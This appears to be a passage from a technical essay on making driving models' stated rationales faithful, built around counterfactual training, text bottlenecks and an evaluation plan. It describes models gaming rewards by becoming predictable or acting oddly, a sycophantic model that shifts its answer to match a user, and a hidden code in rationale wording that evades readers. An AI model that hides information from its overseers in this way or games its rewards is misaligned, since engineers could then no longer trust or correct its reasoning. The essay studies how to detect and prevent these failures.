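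Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models with a reward of this kind in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a cue to two-option questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A reader model was given the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. To help the reader model, the reasoning had to include the cue's influence if the cue had changed the answer, and not include it otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether deferring to the professor was sensible.

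This worked well for cues. On questions about logical entailment, the reader detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model first gave reasons for "yes", then wrote that it would adjust to the user's view, and answered "no".

Much of the efficiency came from rewriting. When a model's reasoning misled the reader, the same model rewrote it to state the cue's influence directly, then trained on the new version. With rewriting, training took two hours to reach a score that took reinforcement learning alone more than ten. Rewriting could matter even more for driving, where models hardly ever write "because the car was already slowing", so reinforcement learning has little to strengthen. A developer who has found this cause by editing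 the ego history can add the sentence to the training data.

The method was much weaker for general changes to a question, such as asking about a different material. The reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from answers that were easier to predict without the reasoning. The method also had difficulty with cues against an answer, where a combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53 to 57, versus 34 to 72 for cues that supported an answer. Training on cues did not carry over to general changes, and the models usually lost 1 or 2 points of accuracy on the questions themselves. Changing a traffic light to green resembles a cue, but the unforeseen situations that worry engineers are more like the general changes.

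*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested trained explanations of language models' mistakes and unusual behaviour on cases held out of training, using five reader models. The explanations improved weak readers' predictions but worsened those of strong readers, because they made specific, confident claims about changed inputs that were often wrong. A developer who used a weak reader to compute the training reward could therefore see the reward rise while her engineers' predictions got worse.

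A driving model could also increase this reward by becoming easier to predict. If a car stops in every edited scene, for example, readers can predict its behavior without a rationale. Rewarding only the improvement over predictions made without the rationale removes that incentive, but the model could then increase its reward by behaving oddly and describing that behavior in the rationale. Freezing the planner while training the model to write rationales prevents both, because the reward can't change how the car drives.

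The amount of computing is manageable. With four edits and 16 sampled rationales per scene, the developer needs four extra planner runs and 64 predictions by the reader. Making realistic edits for every camera and frame probably takes more resources.

### Counterfactual training in driving

Driving researchers have also trained models on counterfactuals, but the best-known examples reward models for predicting what would happen on the road, not what they themselves would do. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) simulated alternative manoeuvres in recorded scenes, such as accelerating into a left turn. It used rules to check each manoeuvre for collisions, road boundaries and red lights, then used GPT-4 to turn the results into questions and answers about the consequences. As Chembu and colleagues point out, these examples change the car's action but keep the scene the same. The correct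 answers don't depend on the model, so policies A and B would learn the same ones.

The questions seem to help with driving. Training on them reduced the average collision rate from 3.22% to 1.90% for one of Wang and colleagues' models, which planned without data on the car's own motion. But Song and colleagues found that OmniDrive's approach did little to stop a model from using that motion data as a shortcut.

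*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because its model reasons about its own plan. The model first drafts a sequence of timed manoeuvres in words, such as "keep speed" followed by "decelerate". In difficult scenes, it then writes what would go wrong with this draft, revises it, and plans a path. The training examples came from the model's own failures. However, a larger language model wrote the critiques and was shown the expert's manoeuvres, so the driving model still learns to imitate plausible explanations.

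Training with the critiques lowered the path error by 9% compared with the model that only drafted manoeuvres, from 0.841 to 0.765 metres for the best of six paths. When Peng and colleagues trained on the same difficult scenes without the critiques, the error was 0.791 metres, so about two thirds of the gain came from extra training on those scenes. The rest may come from the critiques, but path error does not measure whether a critique helps a reader predict the model's next action.

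### Making the path depend on the text

A text bottleneck gives the planner the rationale $c$ but not the full scene $x$. The planner samples $a \sim p_\theta(a \mid c, s)$, where $s$ contains only essential inputs, perhaps the current speed and the shape of the lane. Information about the van and the traffic light then has to pass through the text.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that a planner can follow words closely. When they replaced the model's draft with the correct sequence of manoeuvres, the path error fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres, although the planner still had its video and ego history. But the correct sequence and its timing came from the recorded path, so they revealed part of the answer. The sequence also named manoeuvres without giving reasons for them.

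That second limitation matters when designing a bottleneck, because if the planner uses only the word "stop", the stated reason can be arbitrary. A stricter bottleneck would withhold the manoeuvre from the planner and pass on only the causes, such as "red light at the line; van braking 12 metres ahead". If the text left out the van, the car might hit it, so the driving reward would discourage the omission. Even so, the text generator might infer the van from the car's falling speed. The developer would have to withhold the ego history from the text generator too, or edit the history and check whether the text changes.

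Leaving out information makes driving worse. Wang and colleagues compared planners with and without ego status, the data on the car's own motion, over three seconds:

| Model | Path error with ego status | Path error without | Collisions with | Collisions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Q | 0.33 m | 1.98 m | 0.30% | 3.79% |
| Omni-L | 0.40 m | 2.34 m | 0.35% | 1.90% |
| BEV-Planner | 0.35 m | 0.55 m | 0.34% | 0.59% |

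The two OmniDrive models, which plan with a language model, lost far more than BEV-Planner, which doesn't use one. Much of the loss may therefore depend on how well a design can estimate motion from images. The losses are also measured as distances from recorded paths, which favours models with ego status. Song and colleagues' model lost much less when only the history was missing than when the current speed and navigation goal were missing too. Hiding the history in a random share of training examples is probably a sensible compromise. This weakens the shortcut but doesn't guarantee that the planner uses the text, because it can still go directly from the images to a path.

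A developer could also directly reward a model for depending on its text. Foutter and colleagues tried two ways, and Gemini was used to grade the outputs for consistency. In the first, the reward was higher if the rationale raised the model's confidence in its own path. Only 25.0% of the resulting outputs were graded consistent throughout, a lower share than before the training, and the path error was 5.55 metres. In the second, the reward was higher if the model's path was more probable after its own rationale than after rationales for different manoeuvres. That version reached 43.9%, about the same as training on path accuracy alone. The training may well have made the planners more dependent on their text, but it didn't make the text much easier for an outside reader to reconcile with the scene and the path.

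A text generator and a planner that train together may develop a private code, in which different wordings of the same reason signal different actions. The generator might write "because the light is red" before braking early and "due to the red light" before braking late. Eight such wordings can carry three bits of information, enough to select one of eight paths, though they would all mean the same thing to a reader. An auditor can test for this by rewording the rationale without changing its meaning and seeing whether the path changes. During training, a separate model could reword every rationale before the planner receives it, but this adds delay and may lose details such as distances.

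Paraphrasing a rationale doesn't remove a code carried by its meaning. If "pedestrian ahead" has come to mean "brake hard", every paraphrase will still mention a pedestrian. A grounding check would catch this when the road is empty, but when a pedestrian is present, only an edit that removes the pedestrian would reveal it.

### Leaving the working rationale ungraded

A developer could also use separate texts for the engineer and the passenger. The engineer's text is the working rationale, which the driving model writes before the path. Only the driving reward affects this rationale, and its wording earns no reward. A separate model then reads the scene, the path and the working rationale, and writes a short message for the passenger, such as "Stopping for traffic ahead". Graders can score this message for clarity and accuracy about the road. The second model needs its own weights, because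 training a single model to write polished messages can also change its reasoning.

The main argument for this arrangement is that it protects useful admissions such as "no traffic light detected". OpenAI's advice to keep automated graders away from a language model's reasoning follows the same logic.

Ungraded text may become unreadable or empty, as it did in some of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs. Foutter and colleagues' path-only model is some evidence against this. Its reward contained no term for the text or even its format, yet the share of fully consistent outputs rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. Most of the improvement was in how well the text matched the path, which may only mean that the paths had improved. The descriptions fitted the images only slightly better.

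Peng and colleagues' model wrote critiques for only 8 to 22% of scenes, depending on the version. Forcing it to write one every time raised the path error from 0.77 to 0.93 metres. Missing explanations are a milder problem than empty ones because they mislead nobody, but they still leave the engineer without information about most of the car's decisions.

The harder problem is that a driving model learns to write rationales from human-style labels. If the planner doesn't use the text, an ungraded rationale stays roughly as it was after fine-tuning, readable and plausible but no more informative. Leaving the text ungraded can therefore preserve an informative rationale, but it can't be relied on to create one.

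Training deliberately rewards plausibility in the passenger's message, which is acceptable for reassurance but not for an accident report. The developer should store both texts and mark the passenger's message as unsuitable evidence of why the car acted.

### A plan for one developer

Suppose a developer has a model much like Alpamayo, which takes camera images and ego history as input and generates a rationale before the path. She wants her engineers to be able to rely on the rationales.

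She starts by fine-tuning on labels like NVIDIA's, which teach the model to find hazards and describe them in specific terms. She hides the ego history in some examples. Then she trains the driving with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress, safety and obeying traffic lights. She keeps the check that the stated manoeuvre matches the path. She drops the critic's reward for agreement with a reference rationale, because it can lead the model to replace a true cause with the annotator's.

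She then makes the most important labels. She selects 5,000 scenes from just before the car changes speed and makes four edited versions of each: one with the light changed, one with the vehicle ahead removed, one with both changes, and one with the car's own motion history replaced by one of steady speed. After running the planner on all 20,000 edited scenes, she knows fairly well what affects this planner's decisions. A fixed procedure turns the results into new labels, such as "stopping for the van; the light has no effect" or "continuing to slow; neither the van nor the light has an effect". The procedure marks the cause as undetermined when the four edits don't settle it.

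She fine-tunes the text generator on these labels and keeps the planner frozen. If the planner takes the text as input, its paths may still change, so she repeats the runs and corrects the labels before each new round, much as Hase and Potts did for their language models. She gives the working rationale no other reward and uses a separate model to write the passenger's messages.

She keeps 500 scenes and two kinds of edit out of training for the final test, such as removing a pedestrian and reversing the sideways part of the ego history. If she trained on these edits, a good score might only mean that the model had learned what to write about them. Two groups of engineers predict the model's action in each edited scene, and only one group sees the rationales. As a second check, a strong language model that played no part in training does the same task. She also rewords a sample of rationales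 to see whether the model's paths change.

She writes down the stopping rule before she sees any results. The rationales must improve the engineers' accuracy by at least 5 points, the 95% interval must exclude zero, and neither kind of edit may show a clear loss. The 5 points are her own judgement of what would justify the engineers' time. Suppose the engineers are right 71% of the time without the rationales and 74% with them. With 1,000 independent predictions per group, the standard error of the difference is

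$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29 + 0.74 \times 0.26}{1000}} \approx 0.020,$$

so the interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. The rationales fail, and she does not release any version whose safety case relies on them. She could still release the driving software without them if its own safety tests are good enough.

If the model drives through a red light after the vehicle ahead is edited out of the image, she repeats the scene in a simulator to rule out a flaw in the edit. If the model runs the light there too, she holds the release until she has fixed the planner, however well the rationale described the junction.
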